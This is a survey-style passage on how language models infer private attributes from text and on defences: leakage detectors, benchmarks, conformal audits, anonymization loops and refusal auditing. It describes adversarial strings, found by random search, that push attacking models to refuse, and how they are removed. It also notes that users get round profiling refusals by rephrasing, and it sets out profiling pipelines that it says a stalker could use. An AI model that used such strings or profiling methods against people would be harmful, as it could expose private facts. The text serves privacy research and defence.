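Whether a group of cues counts as disclosing an attribute depends on what the guessing model knows. *QuasiLeak-Bench* tested 500 groups of cues on three models that had played no part in building the benchmark. Each model's first guess was right for 67% to 71% of the groups, compared with about 20% by chance. All three were right for 55.8% and at least one was right for 80.0%, so for about a quarter of the groups the verdict depended on which model played the recipient. None of the three guessed the attribute for the remaining fifth, although the model that had checked the groups during construction considered them revealing. A recipient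 with special knowledge can infer more than any of these models, as Fairoze and colleagues showed with decoders trained on one assistant's outputs.

A detector also needs a threshold for the guesser's confidence. The benchmark uses

lift = (S − b) / (1 − b)

where S is the model's confidence in the true value and b is the confidence that a uniform guess among the possible answers would deserve. A group counts as revealing if its lift is at least 0.50. For health conditions b is 0.14, so the model must be at least 57% confident.

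Suppose a message raises the probability that a guest has diabetes from 1% to 40%. The odds grow by a factor of 66, which is a large disclosure in Dalenius's sense. But the lift is only (0.40 − 0.14) / 0.86, or 0.30, so the message would count as unrevealing. The formula understates what a message discloses about rare conditions because it starts from a uniform guess (here 0.14) instead of the base rate (1%).

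*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) compares the guessing model's confidence after reading the text with its confidence without any cues, and excludes attributes that the model can guess unaided. A guess that anyone could make, such as that an unknown adult has no criminal record, therefore does not count as disclosure by the text.

A detector on the sender's side can use information that the recipient lacks. *QuasiLeak-Bench* gives each detector the message, the sender's true attributes and instructions about which of them to hide. The detector must name each attribute that the message reveals against those instructions and quote all the cues that reveal it, so that the sender knows what to change. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall, with partial credit for incomplete groups of cues.

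| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B, the best model that fits on a home computer | 24.2 |
| Best of seven existing privacy detectors | 6.2 |

The three best models run on their developers' servers, so a sender would have to show a private message to one company to check whether it is safe to send to another. Training a small model for the task may remove this obstacle. A model with 4 billion weights, fine-tuned on 3,500 of the messages, scored 79.8 on 1,000 others, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 75.6.

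However, the same process produced all these messages, and at least one of two judging models rated the wording unnatural in about half of those they checked, so the small model may have learned partly to recognize planted phrases. The evidence against this is that the researchers also planted harmless decoys, and the model flagged only 0.3% of them.

Real messages are harder to label. The University at Buffalo's *Protecting Privacy as You Chat* (2026) describes a collection of nearly 250,000 real chatbot queries, in which an AI system marked more than 150,000 revealing phrases. The researchers used the collection to train small models that could one day run on people's own devices and warn them. Since the labels are the AI system's judgments, they don't show whether the inferred facts were true.

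Human reviewers add little to what a model finds. Four privacy and language-processing researchers who wrote the benchmark scored 23.0 on 200 messages without help. When they could see Claude Opus 5's answers, they scored 53.7, below the 60.1 Claude scored alone. They found only 2 of the 32 groups Claude had missed and left out 14 of the 94 it had found. Ordinary users would probably do no better.

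### Control runs

A correct guess doesn't show where the evidence came from. In the earlier example, Paula's assistant asked for a quiet room because of her meeting. If Paula also had insomnia and the recipient guessed it, a detector that compares the guess with what the recipient expected before reading the message would flag it. But a control run without her medical notes would still produce the request, showing that the notes weren't its source.

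The first detector measures what the recipient learned, which is probably what the user cares about. A developer also needs to know what the medical notes contributed, which the control run measures, since hiding those notes from the assistant would not have changed the message.

Control runs require access to the notes and the assistant, so recipients and most outside auditors can't do them. They also have to be repeated, because an assistant words its replies differently each time. If the recipient would guess diabetes from one in five messages written without the notes, a developer who does only one control run per message will wrongly clear one in five leaking messages. Comparing ten replies per case, as Huang, Fu and colleagues did, is practical for rating an assistant before release, but checking a single e-mail this way means generating it many times.

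The method can't test for facts recalled from a model's weights, since removing notes leaves the weights unchanged. Membership inference is a similar test for whether a record was in the training data, but it barely beat chance in experiments by Luo and colleagues.

### Removing cues to find the ones that matter

Someone who wants to fix a message needs to know which words to change. In the earlier example with invented figures, the travel coordinator put the probability of diabetes at 80% after reading requests for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. Without the breakfast request the probability would be 29%, and without the refrigerator request it would be 9%, so the refrigerator request contributes more to the inference.

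Removing one cue at a time fails to detect disclosure when the cues are redundant. If a traveller asks for a certified kosher meal and wants to be back before sundown on Friday, most recipients could guess from either request that the traveller is Jewish. Removing only one request changes little, so each looks harmless. A detector would have to try combinations of cues, and ten cues have 1,023 possible combinations. Such redundancy is common in *QuasiLeak-Bench*, where three cues were revealing without the fourth in 63% of the four-cue groups that the researchers traced.

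A forum user may leave hundreds of cues over the years. GraphProfiler, which Khan and colleagues presented in September 2026, narrows the search by recording where each cue came from:

1. GPT-4o reads each post and extracts details about the writer, such as studies, habits and places, and the relationships between them. The system stores these as a graph in which every item links back to its post.
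2. For each attribute, the system retrieves the relevant parts of the graph. GPT-4o then makes a guess and cites the items that support it.
3. The system traces the cited items back to the original posts.

GraphProfiler correctly inferred 86.7% of the attributes in SynthPAI, slightly fewer than a single prompt did, and 84.6% of those for real Reddit users. In both collections, it traced more than 98% of its predictions to particular posts. Those posts typically made up about 3% of a Reddit user's history.

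The cited posts contain much of the evidence. From these posts alone, GPT-4o inferred 58.2% of the SynthPAI attributes, compared with 4.9% from the same number of random posts. But a model can cite a post that made no difference to its guess. To test for this, Khan and colleagues chose from each collection 30 users whose attributes GraphProfiler had inferred correctly. They deleted the cited posts, rebuilt the graph and repeated the query. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random posts.

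| Posts deleted | Still correct on SynthPAI | Still correct on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Random posts | 80.9% | 88.3% |
| Cited posts | 66.4% | 73.3% |

The first row is 100% only because the researchers selected correct inferences. Some of these were probably lucky guesses that would have changed on a second attempt even if nothing had been deleted. This may explain much of the drop after random deletions, which removed only a small part of the Reddit histories. The difference of about 15 points between deleting random posts and deleting cited posts is a better estimate of what the cited posts contributed.

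GraphProfiler inferred that an invented user had a low income from posts mentioning budgeting, part-time work and studying. After the researchers deleted the posts it had cited, it answered "medium". Most inferences survived such deletions, however. Redundant cues are a likely reason, but some of the surviving inferences may be guesses. The Reddit test covered only age and sex, and a model with no evidence can guess someone's sex correctly about half the time.

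Khan and colleagues suggest that people may need to audit and rewrite their posts repeatedly, and warn that a failed guess doesn't prove that nobody can infer the attribute. The method works on any post history someone can collect, so a stalker could use it as easily as the person who wrote the posts.

### Audits with an error guarantee

None of the methods so far limits how often a detector will be wrong about new documents. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (Huang, Haffari and colleagues, 2026) provides such a limit for identity disclosure. Its method lists the people whom a simulated attacker can't rule out and guarantees how often this list includes the right person.

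Suppose a hospital wants to publish redacted case summaries. It simulates an attacker who compares each summary with a database of candidate patients and estimates the probability that each candidate is the patient described.

1. The hospital runs the attack on 100 summaries whose patients it knows. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of the true patient and of everyone the attacker considers at least as likely.
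2. It sorts the 100 totals. For 95% confidence, the threshold is the 96th smallest, because 101 × 0.95 is 95.95, rounded up.
3. For a new summary, it calculates the same kind of total for every candidate and keeps those at or below the threshold.

If the attacker assigns five candidates probabilities of 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, the running totals are 50%, 70%, 85%, 95% and 100%. With a threshold of 85%, the first three candidates remain.

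The list contains the true patient at least 95% of the time, even if the attacker's probabilities are badly wrong. This requires the new summaries to be exchangeable with the first 100, meaning that every ordering of the combined set is equally likely. The attacker's method and knowledge must also stay the same, and the true patient must be in the database.

In one test, the team tried to match redacted court documents to 1,268 cases. The table gives the median number of cases left as possible matches at 95% confidence.

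| What the attacker knows about each case | Standard redaction | Indirect identifiers redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Basic metadata | 1,268 | 1,268 |
| Keywords | 1 | 4 |
| Case text | 1 | 1 |

Each column uses the same documents, so the differences within it come entirely from the attacker's knowledge. The median also depends on the required confidence. For the entry of 4, requiring 99% confidence raises the median to 19, and requiring 90% lowers it to 1.

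The guarantee no longer holds when its conditions are not met. The team set the threshold for an attacker who had ten blog posts by each author, then tested it with an attacker who had only one. The list contained the true author 83.5% of the time instead of 95%. In another test, the team kept only the 50 most likely candidates to save computing time. The true author was missing from those 50 in 16% of cases, and the success rate fell to 84%. More generally, if the true author is missing from the candidates with probability ρ and the permitted error is α, the guaranteed success rate falls from 1 − α to (1 − ρ)(1 − α).

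A long list of candidates can also make a document look safer than it is. For descriptions of fictional people, the median list contained about 170 of some 400 candidates, yet the attacker's first guess was right half the time. One threshold has to work for both easy and hard documents, so easy ones get long lists too. A poor attacker also produces longer lists. When the team's attacker searched the court cases by keyword, using clues extracted by a language model instead of the whole document, the median list grew from 1 to 20, though the documents were no safer than before.

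The 95% is an average over all documents, so a hospital could meet it even if the audit nearly always failed for a small group of unusual patients. The method suits hospitals and courts, which release many similar documents and know whom each one describes. Someone sending a single e-mail has nothing to calibrate it with. The method could in principle also cover attributes, since it needs only a score for each possible answer, but the main experiments concern identity.

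### Alarms when leaks are rare

A detector that checks everything an assistant writes will process far more harmless messages than leaking ones. Suppose that 1% of a million messages leak, and that a detector catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages.

| | Leaking | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |

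Only about 15% of the outputs the detector flags actually disclose a personal fact. To raise that share to half, the detector could flag no more than 0.9% of the harmless outputs.

Published figures can overstate how reliable a detector's alarms will be if leaks are rarer in use than in the test set. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several cooperating AI agents, uses a language model to judge whether an agent has leaked private data. The researchers tested the judge on 200 passages they had labelled, half of which contained leaks. It caught 92.6% of the leaks and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the harmless passages, so 94% of its alarms were real. With the same error rates and leaks in only 1% of passages, 13% of the alarms would be real. The researchers also chose the judge's threshold using those 200 passages, so it may do somewhat worse on new ones.

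A developer can increase the share of alarms that are real by running the detector only where leaks are likely. If 20% of the messages written with access to medical or financial notes contain leaks, 82% of the first detector's alarms about those messages will be real.

A second, more compute-intensive check also helps. Suppose control runs on the 58,500 flagged outputs confirm 95% of the real alarms and dismiss 90% of the false ones. That leaves 8,550 real alarms and 4,950 false ones, so 63% of the remaining alarms are real. The improvement will be smaller if the same model plays the recipient in both checks and repeats its mistakes.

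False alarms do less damage when the aim is to estimate how often an assistant leaks. The detector flags 5.85% of the million outputs, and a researcher who knows its error rates can recover the true figure:

(5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 1%

This correction is sensitive to small errors when leaks are rare. If the researcher assumed that the detector flagged 5% of the harmless outputs but it actually flagged 5.5%, the estimated leak rate would be about 1.6%.

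### What a detector can certify

When a detector flags nothing, that result covers only recipients whose background knowledge it can simulate. Suppose an assistant writes that its user is never free on the second Tuesday of the month. Most models would not flag this, but a colleague who knows that the local HIV clinic opens only on those days may guess the reason. A better model might account for the clinic's hours, but it would not account for what the user's brother told the colleague at lunch. No detector can cover every recipient's background knowledge, for the same reason that Dwork found no useful database could achieve zero disclosure.

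It is easier to show that messages disclose an attribute than to show that they don't. If a model repeatedly guesses the attribute correctly from an assistant's messages but rarely does so in control runs, the messages disclose it to any recipient who knows as much as the model and tries to infer it. A conformal audit can certify how often the right person stays on the list of candidates produced by one specified attack, as long as the audit's conditions hold.

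If an assistant would have written the same message whatever its private notes contained, nobody can learn anything about the notes from that message, however much they already know. Control runs can't prove that the notes have no effect, because a finite number of replies may miss a rare difference. A developer can ensure that they have none by keeping them away from the model that writes the message, provided that nothing else the model reads depends on the notes.

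## Rewriting or withholding the text that supports the inference

A developer can withhold private notes from an assistant, but someone who writes a forum post can only change the post, usually by deleting identifiers such as names, places and dates.

### Deleting identifiers

Staab and colleagues tested deletion on the Reddit profiles in their dataset. They used Azure Language Service, a commercial Microsoft tool, to replace every name, place, organization, event, date, age, number and sum of money it detected with asterisks, along with words for people such as "husband". GPT-4 still inferred location with about 55% accuracy, down from about 86%.

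The table shows GPT-4's accuracy for the five attributes that the tool could be expected to hide: location, age, occupation, place of birth and income.

| Difficulty, as rated by the annotators | Original comments | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 85.0% | 43.9% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 59.2% |
| 3 | 77.9% | 64.2% |
| 4 | 84.2% | 52.6% |
| 5 (hardest) | 69.2% | 61.5% |

Accuracy fell by 41.1 points on the easiest labels and 7.7 on the hardest. The easiest comments often state the attribute, and the tool deletes the statement. The evidence in harder comments is usually a detail that no list of identifiers covers. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a commenter who laughs about "this left shark thing" and says they walked by to see it live after final exams. The comment names no place, but the left shark was a dancer in the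 halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which was held in Glendale, Arizona.

Level 4 is an exception to the pattern, with a drop of 31.6 points. Annotators had often needed a search engine for these labels, for example to look up a local event, and the tool deletes event names. The level 5 result is fragile because the drop of 7.7 points means GPT-4 got eight of the 13 labels right instead of nine.

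A developer who checked only for leftover identifiers would probably have approved these comments. *A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) criticizes this common way of evaluating anonymized text because it ignores subtler cues that can still identify someone.

### Adversarial anonymization

Staab and colleagues proposed a method that uses a model's own inferences to find the words that need changing:

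1. One model reads the text, guesses the attributes that the writer wants to hide, and explains which details support each guess.
2. Another model receives the text with these guesses and explanations, and removes or generalizes the details.
3. The first model reads only the new version and guesses again. The loop ends when it can no longer infer the attributes, or after a fixed number of rounds.

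Suppose a writer wants to hide their age and has written: "I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. Now I am 25." The sentences come from the paper. With invented rewrites, two rounds might look like this:

| Round | Guess and supporting cue | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, because the writer gives their age | I was 9 when the first iPhone was released. |
| 2 | Born around 1998, because the first iPhone came out in 2007 | I was a child when smartphones were new. |

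A third guess would have to cover a range of ten years or more. Older evaluations score a tool by how many of the revealing words it removes. The first rewrite would score about half, although anyone can still calculate the writer's age from it. Staab and colleagues instead count an attribute as hidden only if a strong model can no longer infer it.

They tested the method on 426 of the Reddit profiles and all eight attributes, with GPT-4 as the final attacker.

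| Version of the comments | Attributes GPT-4 inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Azure's deletions | 66.3% |
| Three rounds of the loop, using GPT-4 | 45.3% |
| Five rounds | 41.6% |

Even after five rounds, the rewritten comments scored higher than Azure's for utility, a measure that combines readability, preserved meaning and shared wording. Fifty people who rated synthetic examples also scored the rewritten texts higher. On scales from 0 to 1, they gave them 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's. However, the score for meaning fell as the rounds continued, from 0.79 after one to 0.67 after three.

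The guesses made the rewriting more effective. When GPT-4 had the same instructions but no guesses, five rounds of rewriting protected the writers less than two rounds of the full loop.

The loop hides precise facts much better than broad ones. After three rounds, GPT-4 named the right city for 1.3% of the relevant labels, compared with 24.6% after Azure's deletions. For countries, the figures were 46.1% and 59.2%. References to a city are usually specific and easy to remove, while evidence of a country may be spread across spelling, prices and holidays. Because knowing someone's city narrows the search far more than knowing their country, the loop's 41.6% average probably understates how well it protects identity.

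Part of that 41.6% may also be guesswork. In one case, the loop had removed every mention of a writer's sex, but GPT-4 still guessed correctly that she was a woman because she was writing about lipstick. The accuracy figures include correct guesses GPT-4 would have made without reading the text, so it is unclear how much evidence remained. GPT-4 did report relying more often on general likelihood instead of direct evidence.

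### General details and false ones

A rewriter can make a detail vaguer or replace it with a false one. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, adapted the prompt that Staab and colleagues use for rewriting. The prompt allows the model to change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I".

Frikha, Walha and colleagues (2024) deliberately break this rule in *IncogniText*. Their method picks a false value for the attribute, such as a low income for someone with a middle income, and rewrites the text as if that were true. It stops once its own model guesses the attribute wrong. They tested it on 525 synthetic texts, using Microsoft's Phi-3-small both to rewrite the texts and to guess the attributes.

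| Method | Attacker correct | Utility score |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 71.2% | 100 |
| Generalizing, as in the loop by Staab and colleagues | 43.2% | 98.8 |
| Generalizing, but stopping once the guess is wrong | 36.0% | 99.0 |
| Adding cues to a false value | 9.5% | 92.6 |
| The same, with the rewriter also told the true value | 7.2% | 92.2 |

The false value accounts for most of the improvement, since it is the only difference between the third and fourth rows. The 7.2% somewhat overstates the protection because the attacker was the model that had tested the rewrites. When other models did the rewriting, Phi-3-small was right 13.5% to 15.4% of the time. On 196 real Reddit posts, false details reduced accuracy from 73.0% to 12.8%, compared with 40.8% for generalizing.

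Utility fell because the model that graded the texts treated the added cues as made up. Frikha and colleagues reply that the writer wants the cues there. But a false detail misleads every reader, including those whose help the writer needs. Someone with a middle income who asks how to save for a house may get advice about benefits they can't claim. A generalized question gets a less specific answer but doesn't mislead the people who reply. If an assistant invented a detail in a message to a travel coordinator, it would also be lying on the user's behalf.

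Counting wrong guesses as successes also ignores the harm they can do, as when Anna's manager wrongly concluded that she was pregnant.

False details can reveal the truth to an attacker who knows the method. If a rewriter always presents women as men and men as women, the attacker can simply reverse each guess. If there are three income levels, and one rewritten post suggests a low income and another a high one, the attacker can conclude that the true level is the middle one. Frikha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may be able to identify the true value because it is missing from several texts. They suggest choosing the value that the rewritten text will point to at random from all values, including the true one, as in the drug survey with coin flips. That choice would then reveal little or nothing, but the text would still contain any cues that the rewriter overlooked.

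They also tested DP-BART, an older differentially private method that adds random noise as it rewrites text. With ε at 1,000, the attacker was right 27.8% of the time, but the utility score fell to 39. With ε at 2,500, the text stayed readable, but the attacker was right 62.5% of the time. An ε of 1,000 allows the probability of an output to change by up to a factor of exp(1,000), so even the stricter setting gives no meaningful privacy guarantee.

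### Adding text that makes a model decline

In February 2026, Yan and colleagues published a defence that combines rewriting with text aimed at the attacking model. To rewrite the text, the system finds the words that a small model attends to most when it guesses the attribute. A larger model receives these words with a step-by-step explanation of the guess, then changes the parts of the text that support the guess.

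The system then adds a short string to the text, which it finds by random search, repeatedly replacing a few tokens and keeping the changes that make a refusal more likely. The search first makes "I" the most likely start of the attacking model's reply, then makes "cannot" or "apologize" the most likely next word. The search needs the attacking model's word probabilities, so Yan and colleagues could use it only with open models. The table shows accuracy on synthetic texts, with GPT-4o as the rewriter.

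| Attacking model | No defence | Rewriting only | Rewriting and added string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 49.7% | 18.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | not tested |

An attacker can still guess at random when a model refuses, which raises the success rate for the three open models to about 14%.

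Alibaba's Qwen2.5 often refused at first but then answered. For this model, Yan and colleagues searched for a string that makes a false value more likely. The string reduced accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3% on its own and to 4.4% when added to rewritten text.

The more detailed guidance helped a weak rewriter most. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the text with this guidance, GPT-4o inferred 28.4% of the attributes, compared with 39.0% after the loop by Staab and colleagues. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, the loop by Staab and colleagues did slightly better, with 25.7% of the attributes inferred.

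A writer usually doesn't know which model will read a post, so the string also has to work on models that weren't used to find it. Yan and colleagues tuned one string on three Llama models and tested it on two newer models. Accuracy fell from 33.1% to 6.9% on one and from 54.1% to 0% on the other. Both are closely related to the models used in the search, so the results are weak evidence that the string would work on GPT-4o or Gemini.

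An attacker who suspects such a string can also remove it. Cutting up to 64 characters from the end of the text raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 1.7% to 27.4%. When GPT-4o cleaned the text first, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.9%. The string may hinder automatic profiling by a known model, but without the rewriting step the original sentences remain in full, and any person can still draw conclusions from them.

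### People compared with automatic rewriters

The 240 participants in *Beyond PII* each read four short comments from SynthPAI and rated how likely it was that a model could infer each of eight attributes. Every comment revealed one attribute. Participants marked that attribute as inferable 48% of the time, compared with the 40% expected from random answers. They recognized more than 60% of the comments that revealed a location or relationship status, but only 21% of those that revealed an occupation.

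The researchers then told them which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite it. They gave ChatGPT the same information and one attempt. They also tried Rescriber, a tool that detects personal details and replaces or generalizes them.

| Rewriter | Rewrites that hid the attribute |
|---|---|
| Participants | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, with more general terms | 12% |

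Rescriber's percentages cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change.

A good rewrite depends on finding the words that support the inference. One invented commenter, a taxi driver, wrote that people respected him more for driving them around. A participant changed this to giving them rides, which still suggested a driver, while ChatGPT changed it to "interacting with them". A participant did better than ChatGPT on a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. The participant wrote about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man, and left out the ornate decoration.

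The researchers examined the strategies participants used in 124 rewrites. Participants paraphrased in 60% of them, and paraphrasing hid the attribute in 37% of those cases. Generalizing hid it in 67% of the rewrites that used it, and deletion in 63%. These success rates are useful only for comparing strategies, because the researchers selected similar numbers of successful and unsuccessful rewrites.

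Some failures may have had little to do with the rewriting. The comment "Even eating out feels like luxury now" supposedly reveals a middle income, but a model might guess a middle income even for a writer it knew nothing about. Rewording can't prevent such a guess, so the success rates for both people and ChatGPT may be too low.

### Giving an assistant less to reveal

An assistant's developer can limit the information the model receives. In the hotel example, a separate program could pass on the travel dates, the Friday meeting and the vegetarian diet, and leave out the medical and tax records. Computer scientists call this data minimization.

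InferPriv's control runs show what an assistant would write without the sensitive notes. Withholding them would seldom have made the reply unusable, because almost none of the benchmark's tasks depended on them.

Choosing the notes is difficult. Removing only those that name an illness isn't enough, because a note about insulin still points to diabetes. The program that selects the notes must read all of them and predict what the task requires, and it may leave out something the user wanted, such as the refrigerator. Some revealing facts can't be withheld at all. If a traveller needs a certified kosher meal, the assistant has to know, even though this suggests the traveller's religion.

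When a task does need a fact, the assistant can sometimes state it less precisely. *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (Fujita, Nishiyama and Sakuma, 2026) tests whether models do this when instructed. It arranges places, ages, ethnicities and occupations in levels from coarse to fine. Each instruction sets the finest level the model may reveal, and an output violates the instruction if a reader can identify anything finer. In the example shown in the table, a person was born in San Francisco, and the model may mention only the country of birth.

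| Output | Level revealed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Based in the United States | Country | Yes |
| From California | State | No |
| From San Francisco | City | No |

A filter that searches for "San Francisco" would miss the mention of California.

Eleven models each completed 16,105 tasks based on invented profiles. On average, they revealed more than the limit allowed in 10.0% of the cases where they could have done so, with GPT-4o as judge, or 13.7% with Claude Sonnet 5 as judge. In 62% of the violations that GPT-4o found, the output revealed less than the exact fact. A search for the exact fact and its common variants missed 82% of the violations.

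In most violations, the reader had to infer the fact. One model was told not to reveal a special-education teacher's occupation, but wrote that the person "specializes in designing and implementing individualized education programs". In another case, a mention of 45 years of work experience revealed that someone was no longer young.

The violation rate depended much more on the task than on the model. Average rates ranged from 6.5% to 13.2% across models. When the instructions prohibited any mention of occupation, the rate was 0.2% for recommending productivity habits and 68.7% for describing the person's professional background. A developer who asks a model to describe someone's professional background without mentioning their occupation has given it contradictory instructions. The models usually disclosed the occupation and rarely pointed out the contradiction.

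Coarser limits were also harder to follow for occupations. For people with a specific job in their profile, models broke the limit in 15.7% of cases when they were allowed to name a narrow group of roles, and in 35.6% when they were allowed to name only the broad sector. Any useful description of someone's work tends to reveal more than the sector. When the limit was the country of birth, models broke it in only 0.6% of cases.

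Limiting the detail about a fact doesn't determine whether the output should include it at all. The models revealed something about the attribute in 26% of outputs for tasks that did not require it. In hiring recommendations, where the attribute was age, race or ethnicity, they did so in 36.3% of outputs.

PDC-Bench gives the model the exact fact and relies on the model to be discreet. A developer could instead replace "San Francisco" with "United States" in the notes before the model reads them. The model could then reveal the city only through other details, but there may be many. The profile in the paper's example also mentions a degree from UC Berkeley, which is across the bay from San Francisco.

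### Stronger attackers and copies that remain

A rewrite that prevents one model from identifying someone may not stop a better one. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 of the interviews released by Anthropic. An AI agent with web search had already linked each of these to a person or a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. The researchers anonymized the transcripts in several ways and had three newer models try to link them again.

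| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio, which removes identifiers | 26 to 40 |
| The loop by Staab and colleagues | 10 to 12 |
| AURA, the new method | 0 to 7 |

The ranges cover the three attacking models and, for AURA, several versions of the method. The older loop hides eight listed attributes, but an agent that can search the web may need only an unusual project or career change to identify someone. AURA therefore has a model with web search list the details that could identify the particular person. It then masks the risky passages, generates several replacements for them, and keeps the version that reveals least. The rewritten transcripts retained only 72% to 76% of the combinations of facts that Li and colleagues considered useful for research.

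Rewriting can also disguise a cue without removing it. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model to anonymize text, rewarding rewrites that hid attributes and kept the meaning. When they penalized only correct guesses by the attacker used in training, the model learned to reword a cue just enough to fool that attacker. A stronger attacker could still recover the attribute. They fixed this by penalizing every confident guess, right or wrong, so that the model had to delete the cue. IncogniText may have the same weakness, because it stops as soon as its own model guesses wrong.

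A writer can't test a post against models that don't exist yet. The comments in the Reddit experiment dated from 2012 to early 2016, and Staab and colleagues took them from a public archive years later. Editing an old post would not change such copies, and anyone who found both versions could see which details the writer wanted to hide.

### Who sees the original

Anonymizing a text with a commercial model, like using the best detectors, means sending the original to the company that runs the model. A model on the writer's own machine avoids this. In tests by Staab and colleagues, the open model Llama 3.1 70B came close to GPT-4, but it is too large for most home computers. *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that on smaller models the loop can destroy much of a text's usefulness.

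*Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) has a large model run the loop on many texts, then trains a small model for the task on the resulting guesses, rewrites and ratings. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh added their system of rewards to this approach, using a model with 8 billion weights. At first the model learned to hide private information by producing almost empty texts, so they required each rewrite to have between half and twice as many words as the original. The trained model removed more private information than the loop did with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5, and cost about 1% as much to run as GPT-4o.

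Frikha and colleagues trained an even smaller rewriter, with 1.5 billion weights, to insert false details. The training lowered the attacker's accuracy on the rewritten text from 40.8% to 18.1%, but it also lowered the rewriter's utility score from 94.3 to 88.2. Both teams tested their small models only on synthetic comments.

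## Refusals, private training and unlearning

A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, limit what it learns from any one person's data, or make it forget facts it has already learned. How much each method helps depends on whether the model recalls a personal fact from its weights, guesses it from a name, or infers it from the context.

### How often models refuse to profile people

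In their 2023 experiment, Staab and colleagues also counted how often models refused to profile the Reddit users. Models from OpenAI and Meta refused none of the requests, Anthropic's Claude refused 2.8%, and Google's PaLM 2 refused 10.7%. Many of PaLM 2's refusals involved comments about sensitive subjects such as domestic violence, which may have triggered a safety filter unrelated to profiling. The share of requests that PaLM 2 refused because they involved profiling is therefore probably below 10.7%.

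Later experiments mostly report accuracy. If refusals count as wrong answers, this still limits how often a model can have refused. When Du and colleagues gave GPT-5 a single prompt in 2025, it inferred the writer's sex correctly for 93.2% of the SynthPAI labels, so it can have refused for at most 6.8%. In 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named 55% of the anonymous reviewers in a test by Desai and colleagues. It could have refused for up to 45% of them, but a model that strictly refused to unmask people would have named almost nobody. These limits apply only to the prompts the researchers used, such as the guessing game used with SynthPAI.

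### What the rules forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit customers from profiling people or aggregating their private information without authorization. They also prohibit classifying individuals by their behaviour or traits, and give "inferring sensitive attributes" as an example. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners.

The policies govern customers. OpenAI also trains its models to decline requests for certain private information about individuals, even if it is publicly available, according to the company's *Privacy designed with intelligence*. This training fits recall and web search best, because there the user asks for a fact outright. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which described how the company wanted its models to behave, contained a general commitment to safeguarding people's privacy. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026.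 According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the new version is organized around five values, including harm minimization, and models should use judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation.

Deciding whether to refuse a profiling request takes judgment because the same request can be harmful or protective. A stalker can paste in someone's comments and ask what they reveal, and so can the person who wrote them. The writer has authorized the inference only in the second case, but the model usually can't tell the two apart. A model that refused both couldn't help someone check what a hotel request reveals before sending it, or run the rewriting loop by Staab and colleagues, which starts by guessing the writer's attributes.

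A user can also get around a refusal by leaving the person out of the question. The reader in Ohio could ask where drivers make hook turns. There is no reason for a model to refuse that question, and the answer is enough for the reader to place the commuter in Melbourne.

### When a refusal gives away the answer

Suppose a travel coordinator asks several employees' assistants whether their users have a lung disease. If the assistants answer "no" for users without one and decline to answer for users with one, each refusal reveals that the user has a lung disease.

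A weaker pattern of refusals still discloses information about a user's health. Suppose that 2% of the employees have the disease, and that assistants refuse for 90% of ill users and 5% of healthy ones. A refusal is then 18 times as likely for an ill user, so it raises the odds that the user is ill from 1 to 49 to 18 to 49, a probability of about 27%.

*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) deals with this problem in databases. It covers auditors, which are programs that refuse a query if its answer, combined with earlier answers, would reveal someone's data. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, present an example by Nissim that also works with clinic visits.

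Three patients visited a clinic 15 times in total, and the auditor has already disclosed this total. A user now asks for the highest number of visits by any one patient.

| True highest number | What the answer would reveal | Auditor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Someone made 7 visits, but not who | Answer |
| 6 | One or two patients made 6 visits, but not who | Answer |
| 5 | Every patient made exactly 5 visits | Refuse |

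The three patients made 15 visits in total, so the highest count must be at least 5. A count above 5 doesn't reveal which patient it belongs to, so the auditor refuses to give the highest count only if all three patients made 5 visits. A user who knows how the auditor works can infer these counts from the refusal that was meant to hide them.

A refusal can also reveal information when the user combines it with a later answer. In another example from the slides, the values are scores between 0 and 100, and the auditor refuses any query whose answer would narrow someone's score to a one-point range.

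1. The user asks for the sum of Ann's and Ben's scores, and the auditor refuses. Both scores must therefore be between 0 and 1 or between 99 and 100, because any other sum would leave a wider range.
2. The user asks for the sum of Ben's and Carl's scores. The auditor ignores its earlier refusal, sees no danger and answers 50.
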